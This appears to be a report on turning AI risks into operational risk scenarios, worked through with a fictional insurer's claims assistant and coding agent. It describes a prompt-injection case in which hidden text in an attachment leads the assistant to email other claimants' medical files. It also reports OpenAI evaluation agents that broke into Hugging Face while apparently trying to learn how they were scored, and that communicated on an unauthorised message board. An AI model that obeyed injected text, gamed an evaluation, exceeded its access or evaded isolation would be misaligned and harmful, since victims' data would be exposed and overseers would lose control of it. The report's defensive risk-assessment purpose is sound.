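# Operational risk scenarios for deployed AI systems: data exposure, credential leakage, prompt injection and hallucination

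## What is an operational risk scenario for an AI system?

An operational risk scenario is a specific account of how an organisation could suffer a loss during its ordinary work. It describes the cause, the path from the cause to the loss, the asset at stake, the effect, and the conditions needed for the loss to occur. Banks developed these scenarios for rare and expensive failures. Organisations now use them for software that runs on language models, which are AI models that take in text and produce text, code or requests to other software.

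Most organisations start with something vaguer than a scenario, such as an entry for "data leakage" or "hallucination" in their risk register, the list where a firm records what could go wrong. Such an entry is hard to use because nobody can say how often the problem happens, which safeguard addresses it, or whether the IT department or the managers whose staff use the tool are responsible for it.

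Four scenarios recur across organisations that use AI. In data exposure, confidential data reaches a person or system not authorised to hold it. In credential leakage, a password, key or token that grants access reaches an unauthorised party. Prompt injection is text that causes a model to follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user authorised. Hallucination is output that states something false or unsupported as fact, and it becomes an operational risk when a business process relies on it. The examples below use Calder Mutual, a fictional insurer that sells home and motor cover. Its claims staff use an AI assistant that searches policy documents and claim files, summarises what claimants send in, drafts replies and emails some of them without review.

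### Where the practice comes from

The standard definition of operational risk comes from bank regulation. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, sets the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If Calder's assistant sends claim files to a stranger, the definition covers the fine but not the business Calder loses because people no longer trust it.

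That exclusion can leave out most of the damage. *Editor's Letter* (Cruz, 2026), in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, summarises a study of Chinese banks by Wang and colleagues. Their estimate of the capital needed for operational risk rose from about ¥322 billion to about ¥1,688 billion when they included the reputational effects of the same events. An insurer outside the Basel rules can count such effects, provided it says so.

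Banks turned to scenarios because they had plenty of records of small operational losses, such as mistyped payments, but few or none of ruinous ones. The Basel Committee's 2004 rules, known as Basel II, let banks calculate capital with their own models if those models captured severe losses to a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile over one year, roughly the loss that a bank would exceed in one year out of a thousand. The rules also required at least five years of internal loss records. That is too short a history to estimate such a rare loss reliably, so banks also had to use losses at other firms and scenarios based on structured expert opinion. The scenarios could count for more than the data in business lines with few recorded losses and a small chance of enormous ones.

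*Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), from the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, describes how American supervisors expected banks to carry out scenario analysis. Business managers and risk specialists meet in workshops, study past losses inside and outside the bank, and estimate the likelihood and cost of plausible severe events. They record their reasoning, and someone independent challenges it. The agencies warned that participants are overconfident, anchor on the first number they hear, and give too much weight to events that come easily to mind. They also doubted that a bank could credibly mix imagined losses with observed ones in a single dataset.

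The Basel framework has since dropped internal models from the capital calculation. Scenario analysis remains a management tool, and the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) still lists it as a way to examine unlikely but severe events, though it warns that the method is subjective. The original reason for using it applies fairly strongly to AI, because a firm that installed an assistant last year has only one year of records, and the supplier may have replaced the model since.

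### Category, weakness, threat, scenario and incident

People use the word "risk" for at least five different things. One example at Calder shows all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A heading that groups similar risks | Prompt injection |
| Weakness | A flaw or gap that could let harm happen | The assistant can email any address, and nobody checks the message first |
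| Threat | A person, event or circumstance that could cause harm | A fraudster who can file a claim and attach a document |
| Scenario | An account of how the harm could come about | The fraudster hides text in an attachment that instructs the assistant to email him other claimants' files. A handler asks for a summary, the assistant follows the hidden text, and 300 medical reports leave the company. Calder pays for legal claims, customer notices and a fine |
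| Incident | An event that has happened | On 9 March the assistant emails 140 medical reports to an outside address |

The vocabulary comes largely from information security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published by NIST, the US standards institute, uses "vulnerability" for a weakness in governance or supplier relationships as well as in software. Its sources of threat include hostile attacks, human error, equipment or software failures, and disasters or failures outside the organisation's control. It defines a threat scenario as a set of events, ordered in time, that ends in harm. The order matters because an attacker may have to use one weakness before he can use another. If Calder's assistant follows hidden text but cannot send anything, the result may be only a bad summary. If it can send email but ignores hidden text, this attack fails. A review that scores each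 weakness separately can therefore rate both as minor and miss the attack that combines them.

Definitions of AI incidents do not always match a firm's losses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could lead to such harm. These definitions serve public policy. If Calder pays a claim it did not owe because the assistant invented a policy clause, that is an operational loss, but it fits the OECD's list of harms poorly, if at all.

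Categories cause the most confusion, because published lists of AI risks consist almost entirely of them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, issued a new top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it should have). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, even though few incidents have been recorded. They used expert judgement in place of missing loss data, much as in the bank workshops. Their ranking gives Calder a reason to look at prompt injection but no estimate of what an attack would cost.

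### Fitting AI risks into the Basel categories

*Managing the risks of generative AI* (Haidar and Balagué, 2026), a review of 76 peer-reviewed articles in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, is the broadest attempt to connect AI risks to operational risk. Haidar and Balagué used software to group keywords by how often they occur together, and derived five themes from the groups. These include the governance of "shadow" AI, the tools that staff use for work without approval, and the gap between what firms adopt and what they are ready to manage. The review connects the themes to 10 types of risk and then to 36 observed risks, including hallucinations and loss of control, and traces how these arise in six management functions, from strategy to legal compliance.

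Finally, they mapped the results onto what they call the four classical operational risk categories of Basel II, presumably the four sources of loss in the definition (processes, people, systems and external events). They conclude that the risks of generative AI are operational as well as technical and strategic. A firm can use the review to check that it has not overlooked a whole area. However, keywords in journal articles show what researchers write about, not how often losses occur or how large they are.

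The four headings are broad enough to cover almost anything, but the finer classification that supervisors use for loss records, which has seven event types, is harder to apply. In the Basel Committee's table, theft of information falls under external fraud, while breach of privacy falls under clients, products and business practices. The 300 medical reports could go under either. An invented policy clause could be a "model error" under one event type or "model / system misoperation" under another. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* found the same difficulty with the risk taxonomy of ORX, an operational risk body for the financial industry. Most banks put AI risks in their existing categories, but hallucination and prompt injection don't fit naturally into any of the top-level ones. ORX addresses this with a flag that marks an event as AI-related, whatever its category. This seems sensible,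 because a firm can then count its AI losses without first deciding how to classify each one, and the scenario keeps the detail that the category leaves out.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

Writing the path of a scenario requires knowing the system's components. The central one is the model, which takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same request can yield different answers. Hallucination arises at this stage, where no step compares the answer with a reliable source unless the surrounding software adds one.

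The system prompt is text that the operator writes and the software places before each conversation. Calder's system prompt tells the model what tone to use in letters and not to promise payment. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal this text, so a password placed in it can leak. User input is whatever people type, paste or upload. It seems to be the most common route for data exposure. For example, if a handler pastes a medical report into a public chatbot, a company that has no contract with Calder now holds the report.

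Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input so that its answer can draw on them. This creates a risk of data exposure if the search returns files the user should not see, and of prompt injection if a document contains instructions. The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved documents together. Markers separate the parts, and training teaches the model to give the operator's text priority, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore an instruction in a retrieved document, such as a claimant's attachment.

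Tools are functions the system can call, such as searching files, sending email or running code. The model only writes the request, for instance an email address and a message, and ordinary software carries it out. Tools therefore let an injected instruction cause an action. The software needs credentials to sign in to the email server or the claims database. Developers sometimes leave these credentials in code, configuration files or prompts, and a thief who copies one may be able to use the assistant's access without using the model.

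Logs record the system's inputs, its outputs and which tools ran, and investigators cannot reconstruct an incident without them. But logs may also hold a copy of every medical report and stray password that passed through the system, which makes them another source of data exposure and credential leakage.

### From chat to retrieval to agents

Not every system has all these parts, and the risk grows as an organisation adds them. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, traces that growth through 62 interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations. Its running example is a hiring manager who uses AI to draft a job description. With plain chat, the draft may contain invented requirements, or the manager may paste in confidential information. She still decides what to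 do with the text, and can catch an error if she knows the subject.

Retrieval then connects the model to the firm's salary data and personnel policies. The manager asks for pay benchmarks and receives the pay of senior executives. The system has broken no access rule, because she already had permission to open that file, though until now she had no easy way to find it. In a firm like Calder, whose shared folders have built up over many years, this gap in access controls exists before the AI arrives.

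An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. It could go on to post the job advertisement on several sites by itself, so errors could be published before anyone reads the text. van der Meulen and colleagues also describe "autonomy creep", in which managers hand over one small task after another, nobody revisits who oversees the whole, and access granted for one purpose is reused for another. Together, the agents end up making decisions that no one approved as a whole.

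The briefing distinguishes embedded risks, which come with the technology, from enacted risks, which follow from an organisation's own choices. The model's tendency to hallucinate is an embedded risk. Letting the assistant email any address is an enacted risk, and Calder could change that setting today. The interviews show how executives understand their exposure, but they don't measure how often anything goes wrong. They also date from the first half of 2025, when agents were newer in business, so the briefing may well understate the risks from agents.

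Controls are measures that make a scenario less likely, reveal it sooner or limit its damage. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. If Calder restricts the assistant to emailing the address on the claim in question, the inherent risk of the fraudster's attack stays the same, but the residual risk shrinks to cases such as a fraudster who has already changed the address on someone else's claim. Estimating inherent risk takes some imagination because every firm has some controls, so people in a workshop have to agree on which ones they are ignoring.

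Leadership then compares the residual risk with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept. Cruz cites a 2026 Risk.net report in which 40% of banks had breached their appetite for information security risk. He links rising risk to the rapid adoption of AI, but the 40% figure does not separate AI from other causes.

### How the four scenarios differ in cause

Data exposure often requires only a user doing ordinary work, like the handler with the medical report. Prompt injection that leads to serious loss requires an adversary who deliberately wrote the injected text. Hallucination requires no error or malice from the user. For example, a handler asks a sensible question about flood cover, and the system cites an exclusion that does not exist. Credential leakage can begin with a careless developer or a thief.

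The evidence an assessor can use depends on this difference. NIST bases the likelihood of accidents and failures on historical evidence and other data, and the likelihood of attacks on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Hallucination is a failure, so Calder can estimate its likelihood from a sample of the assistant's letters. If it checks 1,000 letters and finds false statements about cover in five, it can expect about 200 such letters among the 40,000 the assistant sends each year. These numbers are invented, but any firm could do the same calculation with its own.

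A similar calculation doesn't work for prompt injection. If testers find that 30 of 100 malicious attachments succeed, Calder learns how often that kind of attempt works, but not how many attempts to expect. A hundred months without an incident are also weak evidence of low risk if no one has yet thought Calder worth attacking. Adversaries also change their timing, method or target to get around safeguards, which NIST calls threat shifting. Supplier updates can change a model's error rate, but they aren't designed to defeat Calder's checks.

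Credential leakage may need both kinds of reasoning in one scenario. For example, a developer might paste a database key into a prompt that is logged, and someone might later find the key and sign in. NIST's method separately estimates how likely an event is to occur and how likely it is to cause harm if it does. Calder can estimate the first by scanning its own code and logs for keys. The second depends on who can reach the log, whether the key still works and what it gives access to.

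## How is a general AI risk turned into a scenario that can be assessed?

An assessor can turn a general risk into a scenario in seven steps: define the use case, trace the data, list what the system can read and do, name the cause, explain how it could lead to a loss, state the conditions and existing controls, and name an owner. Each step replaces a vague part of the risk with a detail that a colleague could check.

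Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, has 1,200 staff and 400,000 customer records, and receives about 60,000 claims emails a year. Its claims assistant reads those emails, searches customer files, drafts replies and sends the simpler ones itself. The company's 50 developers use a coding agent that edits source code and runs commands. Calder's risk register covers both tools with a single entry, which will probably still be true in five years whatever Calder does: "Data leakage through AI. Rating: high. Owner: IT."

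### From "data leakage" to a scenario

Calder first narrows "AI" to one job, the claims assistant's replies to claimants who ask how their claim is going. The assistant sends a reply without review if the email asks nothing else. The coding agent and any public chatbots that staff use are left out and need their own scenarios. Lebo takes a similar view in *What's New about Generative AI Risk?*, written for the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for expressing cyber risk in money. The scenarios worth writing depend on what a firm does with AI and how much of the technology it runs itself.

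The next step is to trace the data. A claimant's email goes from the mailbox into the model's input, where the software adds the results of its search of the customer files. The model's supplier processes the text, the reply goes out, and a copy stays in the log. The search may also rely on an index that stores the files in numerical form, which is easily overlooked as another copy. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS, 2026) warns in version 3 of its AI Governance Framework that attackers can reconstruct much of the original text from such numbers.

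Confidential data could escape from any of these places, and a safeguard at one may not protect another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a defence that stops a model from repeating memorised training data but does not help if the search returns files that the user should not see. Calder limits this scenario to the outgoing reply and leaves the log, the index and the supplier for other scenarios.

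The assistant signs in to the claims system with a single account that can open all 400,000 records, although a reply to one claimant needs only one. It can also email any address. Calder should list the assistant's actual permissions from the system itself, because a design document records only the intended ones. Permissions matter as much as the model's behaviour here. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

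The scenario needs a more specific cause than "AI error". Calder's handlers know that some people write in without a claim number. The assistant then searches by name and may open the wrong file if two customers share a name. This scenario doesn't involve an attack. A fraudster could expose the same records by hiding instructions in an attachment, but that belongs in a separate scenario because Calder would need different safeguards against it.

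The account already meets Lebo's minimum standard for a scenario, since it has an asset (a customer's medical details), a threat (the mistaken match) and an effect (a stranger reads the details). But it doesn't explain how Calder loses money. Suppose two customers are called Margaret Hughes. One asks about her burst pipe, and the assistant opens the other's file, which concerns a car accident. The assistant writes an update that mentions a spinal injury and a settlement offer, and the email software sends it. The recipient complains. Calder then has to investigate and tell the injured customer, and it may have to compensate her and pay a fine.

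Tracing a scenario through to its financial cost matters because similar mistakes can cost very different amounts. Lebo compares a copyrighted image that someone mistakenly adds to a stock library with one that ends up in an image generator's training data. The library's owner can delete the image, but the AI developer may have to retrain its model, which Lebo estimates would cost $1 million to $10 million.

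Calder suffers a loss only if the email has no claim number, another customer has the same name, the assistant picks the wrong file, and no one reads the reply before it goes out. To estimate the likelihood, Calder can start by counting the emails that arrive without a claim number, say 3,000 of the 60,000 (an invented figure). Calder also has two controls, a filter that blocks bank account numbers in outgoing email and a log of every reply. The filter would not stop a sentence about a spinal injury, and the log helps only after someone complains. If a risk register listed these controls without the steps that lead to the loss, a manager might see two safeguards against data leakage and lower the rating.

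The head of claims owns the scenario because she decides which replies go out without anyone reading them first, and she can withdraw that permission at any time. IT, which the old entry listed as the owner, may still own a single control, such as changing the search to require a claim number.

The result fits a one-sentence template:

> When [cause], [system] could [path], which would [effect on asset] and cost [organisation] [loss], if [conditions] and despite [controls]; [owner] is accountable.

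For Calder, the completed sentence is:

> When a claimant emails without a claim number, the claims assistant could open the file of another customer with the same name and quote it in the reply. If no one reviews the reply, it would disclose that customer's medical details to a stranger, and the filter for bank details would not prevent this. Calder would then face an investigation, have to pay compensation and possibly be fined. The head of claims is accountable.

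The sentence is awkward, but two people who read it should agree on whether a given incident fits, which they couldn't do with "data leakage". It also makes a simple fix fairly obvious: the assistant could ask for the claim number before it searches.

### What the risk catalogues contain

Calder found this scenario by looking at its own system. Most teams also consult a published catalogue, partly to avoid missing something and partly because auditors recognise the names. The main difficulty, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025), is that such catalogues collect and define risks well enough but give little or no guidance on which ones apply to a particular use.

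NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) is the broadest of the main catalogues. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* describes it as covering twelve categories of risk, from information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to supply chain integrity. The profile lists hallucination as "confabulation". This range suits a government standard, but an insurer can quickly rule out some of the categories, and the others are about as general as the entry Calder began with.

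OWASP's top ten for language-model applications is narrower and more practical. OWASP (2026) includes attack scenarios and mitigations with the ranking, and maps its entries to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and its own list for agents. Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote now counts for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents for the rest. Misinformation, OWASP's heading for false or unsupported output, rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters put it near the bottom. Excessive agency rose to third, and its rankings in the vote and the incident data were in agreement.

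Prompt injection kept first place despite few recorded cases, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect", meaning that firms work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed and reach the databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if victims failed to notice attacks or if criminals had easier methods.

The same list covers the model as one component of an application. OWASP covers models that have tools, memory and effects on other systems in a separate list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its entries include hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of leaked credentials, poisoned memory, failures that cascade from one automated process to the next, and confident explanations that persuade a person to approve a harmful action. The last entry is "rogue agents", which conceal what they do or act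 on their own initiative. Calder's assistant sends email, so both lists apply to it.

ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. The September 2025 release held 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). It also added a maturity label, which records the strength of the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Calder can use the label to roughly separate laboratory attacks from ones that criminals already use. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques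 and more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. ATLAS does not cover the reply to the wrong Margaret Hughes, because no adversary was involved.

FINOS's catalogue is the closest to an insurer's business. Version 3, dated 26 October 2026, groups risks as operational, security or regulatory, pairs them with mitigations and maps them to standards and laws such as the EU AI Act. Many entries include examples from finance. In one, a system that summarises loan applications invents a previous bankruptcy, and the lender unfairly refuses the loan. This example has a cause, part of a path and an effect, so a lender could quickly build a scenario from it. Another entry covers agents that act beyond their authority, such as a customer service agent that gains access to restricted records. Calder's problem is similar, except that Calder gave its assistant permission to open every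 file.

A catalogue cannot provide Calder's permissions, its count of emails without claim numbers or the name of the manager who can stop unreviewed replies. A team that marks each catalogue entry as "applicable" or "not applicable" can therefore lengthen its risk register without producing any scenarios.

### FINOS's eight steps

FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* gives eight steps for choosing from its catalogue. A team completes these steps before it deploys a system. The table applies them to Calder's coding agent.

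| Step | What the team works out | Calder's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Use case and context | What the system does, whom it affects and where it runs | It writes and tests code for 50 developers, including code for the claims website |
| B. Data | What goes in and what comes out | Source code goes in, and so do error logs that contain real customer names |
| C. Model and technology | The type of model and the technical setup | Calder cannot inspect the supplier's model and has never tested it on its older claims software |
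| D. Output and decision impact | What the output could lead to | A developer reviews each change, but a missed error could underpay thousands of claims |
| E. Regulation | Which laws and rules apply | Data protection law applies to the customer names in the logs |
| F. Security | How someone could attack the system, and how it could fail | The agent reads outside web pages, which may contain injected instructions, and it can run commands |
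| G. Controls | Which safeguards the risks call for, and which exist | Code review exists. Nothing limits which computers the agent's commands can reach |
| H. Decision and documentation | Whether to go ahead, and on what terms | Calder allows the agent on test systems only, removes the names from the logs and records why |

The order is sensible because the team describes the system before it discusses attacks. Step G produces a matrix of risks and controls that an auditor can follow.

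In one of its examples for step A, FINOS suggests that an AI assisting an internal developer has more leeway for error than one that advises clients on investments. That is reasonable for wrong answers, which a developer can test and discard, but less reasonable for access. Calder's coding agent never writes to a customer, yet it can run commands and change the software that handles every claim. A team that decides how strict to be at step A based on who reads the output may not be thorough enough at step F.

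The heuristic's findings also need further work. One sample finding, "prompt injection could cause data leak", links a cause to an effect but does not include a path, an asset or any conditions. Calder would do best to run the heuristic once for each system, pick the findings it is most concerned about, and take each one through the seven steps.

### Borrowing scenarios from other firms

A firm can also start from scenarios that others have written. ORX, the operational risk body, collects them from more than 75 banks and insurers. The *Reference Scenario Portfolio* condenses the 1,487 scenarios in ORX's 2025 library into standard examples. Its first phase has 106 examples covering nine of ORX's 16 main risk types, including information security, technology, models and third parties. ORX scheduled the other seven, including conduct and external fraud, for the last quarter of 2026.

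Each example is a bow-tie, a diagram with the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its impacts on the right. Controls that prevent the event sit between the causes and the event, and controls that limit the damage sit between the event and its impacts. For Calder, the misdirected reply would go in the middle, the missing claim number on the left and the compensation on the right. The diagram would show that the bank-details filter doesn't block this route.

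ORX's *AI Scenario Development Handbook* (2024) contains four complete example scenarios based on subscribers' submissions and five news stories about AI rewritten as scenarios. It maps causes, control failures and impacts to ORX's standard categories, so a firm can compare its own scenario with the industry's. Both resources are for subscribers, so a small insurer may not have access. The handbook dates from March 2024, when few firms were using AI agents, so it would help Calder more with scenarios about the assistant's letters than with those about the coding agent's commands.

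### Automating the search for evidence

Matching a catalogue of risks to a use case takes time, and the result depends on who takes part. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research tried to automate part of this work. Their software takes a description of a use case and a risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy with 24 categories, and combines them into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's speech-command system". A language model splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the system. The software searches the web for evidence for and against each smaller claim, then calculates the probability that the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the software records the risk as relevant. It then produces a "risk card" that lists the use case, the risk and the sources.

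To test this, the researchers took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A language model rewrote each case as a neutral description of a planned system, with no mention of the failure. Because no database records risks that don't apply, ChatGPT invented 120 pairs of a system and an unrelated risk. LITMUS recognised the recorded risk in 196 of the 200 real cases and wrongly reported a risk in 33 of the 120 invented ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that answered the question directly, did about as well, recognising 199 of the real risks and wrongly reporting 32 of the invented ones.

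The results diverged when the researchers reversed the wording and asked whether the risk did *not* apply. GPT-OSS-120B then raised 55 false alarms, against 11 for LITMUS. LITMUS made about as many errors in total as before (34, compared with 37), but it missed 23 real risks instead of four. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to how the claim is phrased, but these figures show only that its total number of errors was stable. The phrasing still matters to an insurer, for whom a missed risk is usually worse than a false alarm.

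LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources, because it takes its citations from search results. In a check of 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, fewer than one in five had the author, year, venue and link all correct. Three experts also reviewed 50 LITMUS records, and LITMUS agreed with the majority in 129 of the 146 judgements that had one (88%). The experts agreed with one another only 72% of the time on average, and 62% on whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted the claim. When specialists differ this much over what the evidence means, a tool can't agree with them much more often than LITMUS did.

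LITMUS made an error in assessing the case of Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. LITMUS was given a neutral description of a system that forecasts house prices. It found papers about highly accurate forecasting models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. The papers may well have been right about their models, but they did not address what happens when a company buys houses based on a forecast.

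The cards also fall well short of scenarios. A sample card for fleet management software lists exposure to toxic content as a relevant risk with a probability of 0.98, because training data from public websites often contains such content. A fleet manager could not act on that information. As Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge, the cards do not give the likelihood or cost of a loss. Calder could use LITMUS to find reading material for a workshop, but its staff would still have to trace the path themselves.

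### Failures that nobody has catalogued

Catalogues and incident records share a weakness because they prepare a team for failures that have already happened. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that they designed the agentic entries explicitly to respond to past incidents. ORX builds its portfolio only from scenarios that firms have already submitted. FINOS (2025) added a section on agents in November 2025, after agents had come into use. LITMUS has the same weakness by design, because a new hazard has little literature behind it and the software classes it as unsupported. Tirupathi and colleagues found this with risks that arise between several agents, which have little published evidence. Their software gives the same verdict when sources contradict a risk and when there are hardly any sources.

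An incident in July 2026 illustrates the objection. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

None of the four scenarios in common use would have covered this, because the threat came from a company's own agents and the victim was another company. A firm that had prepared all four well could have passed every review and still had no plan for this kind of case.

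Still, the catalogues did better than the objection suggests. OWASP had published "rogue agents" as a category seven months earlier, so a team that read the whole list would at least have had a heading to prompt them to consider the risk. Ordinary mistakes also recur, and a catalogue is an easy way to remember them. Calder, for example, is much more likely to send a letter to the wrong Margaret Hughes than to attack another company.

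A better remedy is to start with the losses an organisation cannot accept and the actions that could cause them. Safety engineers have done this for years using methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts list the unacceptable losses and then every action the system can take. For each action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for what could cause each unsafe action or omission.

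Calder can try this on the assistant's power to send email without knowing of any earlier incident. Sending a reply to the wrong person is the Margaret Hughes scenario again, found this time without a catalogue. If the assistant fails to send a reply, a claimant may miss a deadline. If it sends one too early, it may promise a payment that no handler has approved. If it doesn't stop replying, it could exchange messages all night with another company's automatic reply.

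The same questions help with the coding agent. Running a command is unsafe whenever it affects a computer Calder doesn't own, so Calder can write a scenario in which its agent damages another firm's systems and that firm sues. The scenario applies whether the agent followed an injected instruction, misunderstood a test or pursued an aim nobody gave it. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's project leads reason similarly in the 2026 list. They assume someone will eventually fool the model, and advise firms to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

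This approach is harder to apply to systems that can take many different actions. The claims assistant has three main actions (reading email, searching files and sending replies), so asking four questions about each produces only a dozen cases. A coding agent that can run any command has no such short list, and Calder would have to group its actions by effect, such as changing a file, contacting an outside computer or spending money. The analysis can also go wrong at the start if the team misjudges what the system can do. METR found that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Calder therefore has to include the case where its own barriers fail.

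A team can use both methods, but the order probably matters. Starting with a well-known top-ten list is likely to trigger the bias towards memorable events that American bank supervisors warned about. Calder's team should write down its unacceptable losses and unsafe actions before anyone opens a catalogue. It can then go through OWASP's and FINOS's entries and, where an entry has no matching scenario, either write one or record why the entry doesn't apply.

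## How does confidential data leak through AI tools?

Confidential data can leak when staff paste it into a chatbot, when the chatbot's provider keeps or reuses it, or when someone shares a conversation through a link. It can also leak inside the organisation, when an assistant finds a file that too many people have permission to open. Search indexes and logs hold further copies of the data. A fault or break-in at the provider can expose many customers' data at once.

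The word "leak" also covers four events that differ in likelihood, harm and legal consequences. Suppose a handler at Calder Mutual gives a claimant's medical report to a chatbot and asks for a summary.

| Event | What happens to the report | Likelihood | Harm | Broad legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the provider | The provider's computers process it | Certain | Usually slight if a contract limits what the provider may do | Usually lawful under a suitable contract, and probably unlawful without one |
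| Use in training | The provider trains a later model on it | Depends on the account and its settings | Calder can't realistically get the text back out | The provider is using the data for its own purposes, which Calder may have had no right to allow |
| Reproduction by a model | A later model repeats part of it to another user | Low for a text that appears only once in the training data | Serious if the passage identifies the claimant | Disclosure to a stranger, though Calder may never hear of it |
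| Access by an outsider | A stranger reads it on a public page or in a stolen log | Varies by route, with many documented cases | Serious, and may affect thousands of people | A data breach, which can bring a duty to notify, compensation claims and fines |

Stories about staff "leaking" data to chatbots usually describe disclosure to the provider, although readers may imagine a stranger reading the file. This disclosure counts as data exposure if the handler used a personal account, but not if Calder has a contract that covers claim files, because Calder has then authorised the provider to hold the report.

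### Pasting, retention and training

Samsung is the best-known early case. According to *Болтун — находка для ChatGPT*, a Russian news article from Подмосковье сегодня, Samsung engineers put secret source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT on three occasions in 2023, and the company then temporarily banned AI tools. Samsung lost control of the text as soon as the engineers submitted it, because OpenAI then held a copy. The article does not mention any outsider reading the material or ChatGPT repeating it.

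The type of account largely determines what a provider may do with such a copy. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what customers enter in its Business and Enterprise products, but users of personal accounts have to switch training off themselves. Gray (2026), in *Your employees are using AI*, adds that Microsoft does not train its foundation models on Copilot prompts, answers or the company files that Copilot reads. Gray works for an IT supplier, but he is describing the companies' published terms. Two handlers could therefore paste the same report into what looks like the same chatbot and expose Calder to quite different risks.

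A provider that never trains on a conversation may still store it, for example to investigate abuse or comply with a court order, and a thief can steal whatever the provider stores. Calder needs to know how long the provider keeps prompts and uploaded files, which of the provider's staff can read them, and whether deleting a conversation also removes it from backups.

Leaks are hardest to assess when a model reproduces its training data. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which models memorised parts of their training data. They warn that a model can repeat personal or proprietary information, especially if an organisation has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own documents. A firm can therefore create this problem itself. If Calder fine-tuned its assistant on old claim files, the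 model could repeat a detail from one customer's file in a letter to another. Folder permissions would not prevent this, because they restrict access to the files and not to what the model has learned from them.

Attackers can also try to extract such data. In a model inversion attack, they analyse a model's answers to reconstruct sensitive data it was trained on. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* puts the average loss from these attacks at $6.07 million. That average covers only firms that suffered such an attack, so it does not measure how likely a report pasted once into a chatbot is to resurface.

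### Conversations that became public

In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make a shared conversation visible to search engines. Users had to pick a chat and then tick a box, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). OpenAI displayed a disclaimer that the chat could appear in search results, but Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*, the conversations included evaluations of job applicants and proprietary software code.

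OpenAI announced on 31 July that it was removing the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*). OpenAI called the feature short-lived, but copies that other people had already made of the pages could remain after it was removed.

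Something similar happened to Anthropic's Claude in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared conversations. In *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, Nolan (2026) reports that the search stopped working within days, though many of the pages stayed online for anyone who had the link. Nolan also puts the number of ChatGPT conversations exposed in 2025 at almost 100,000, far above the earlier count, but neither figure measures how many contained anything confidential.

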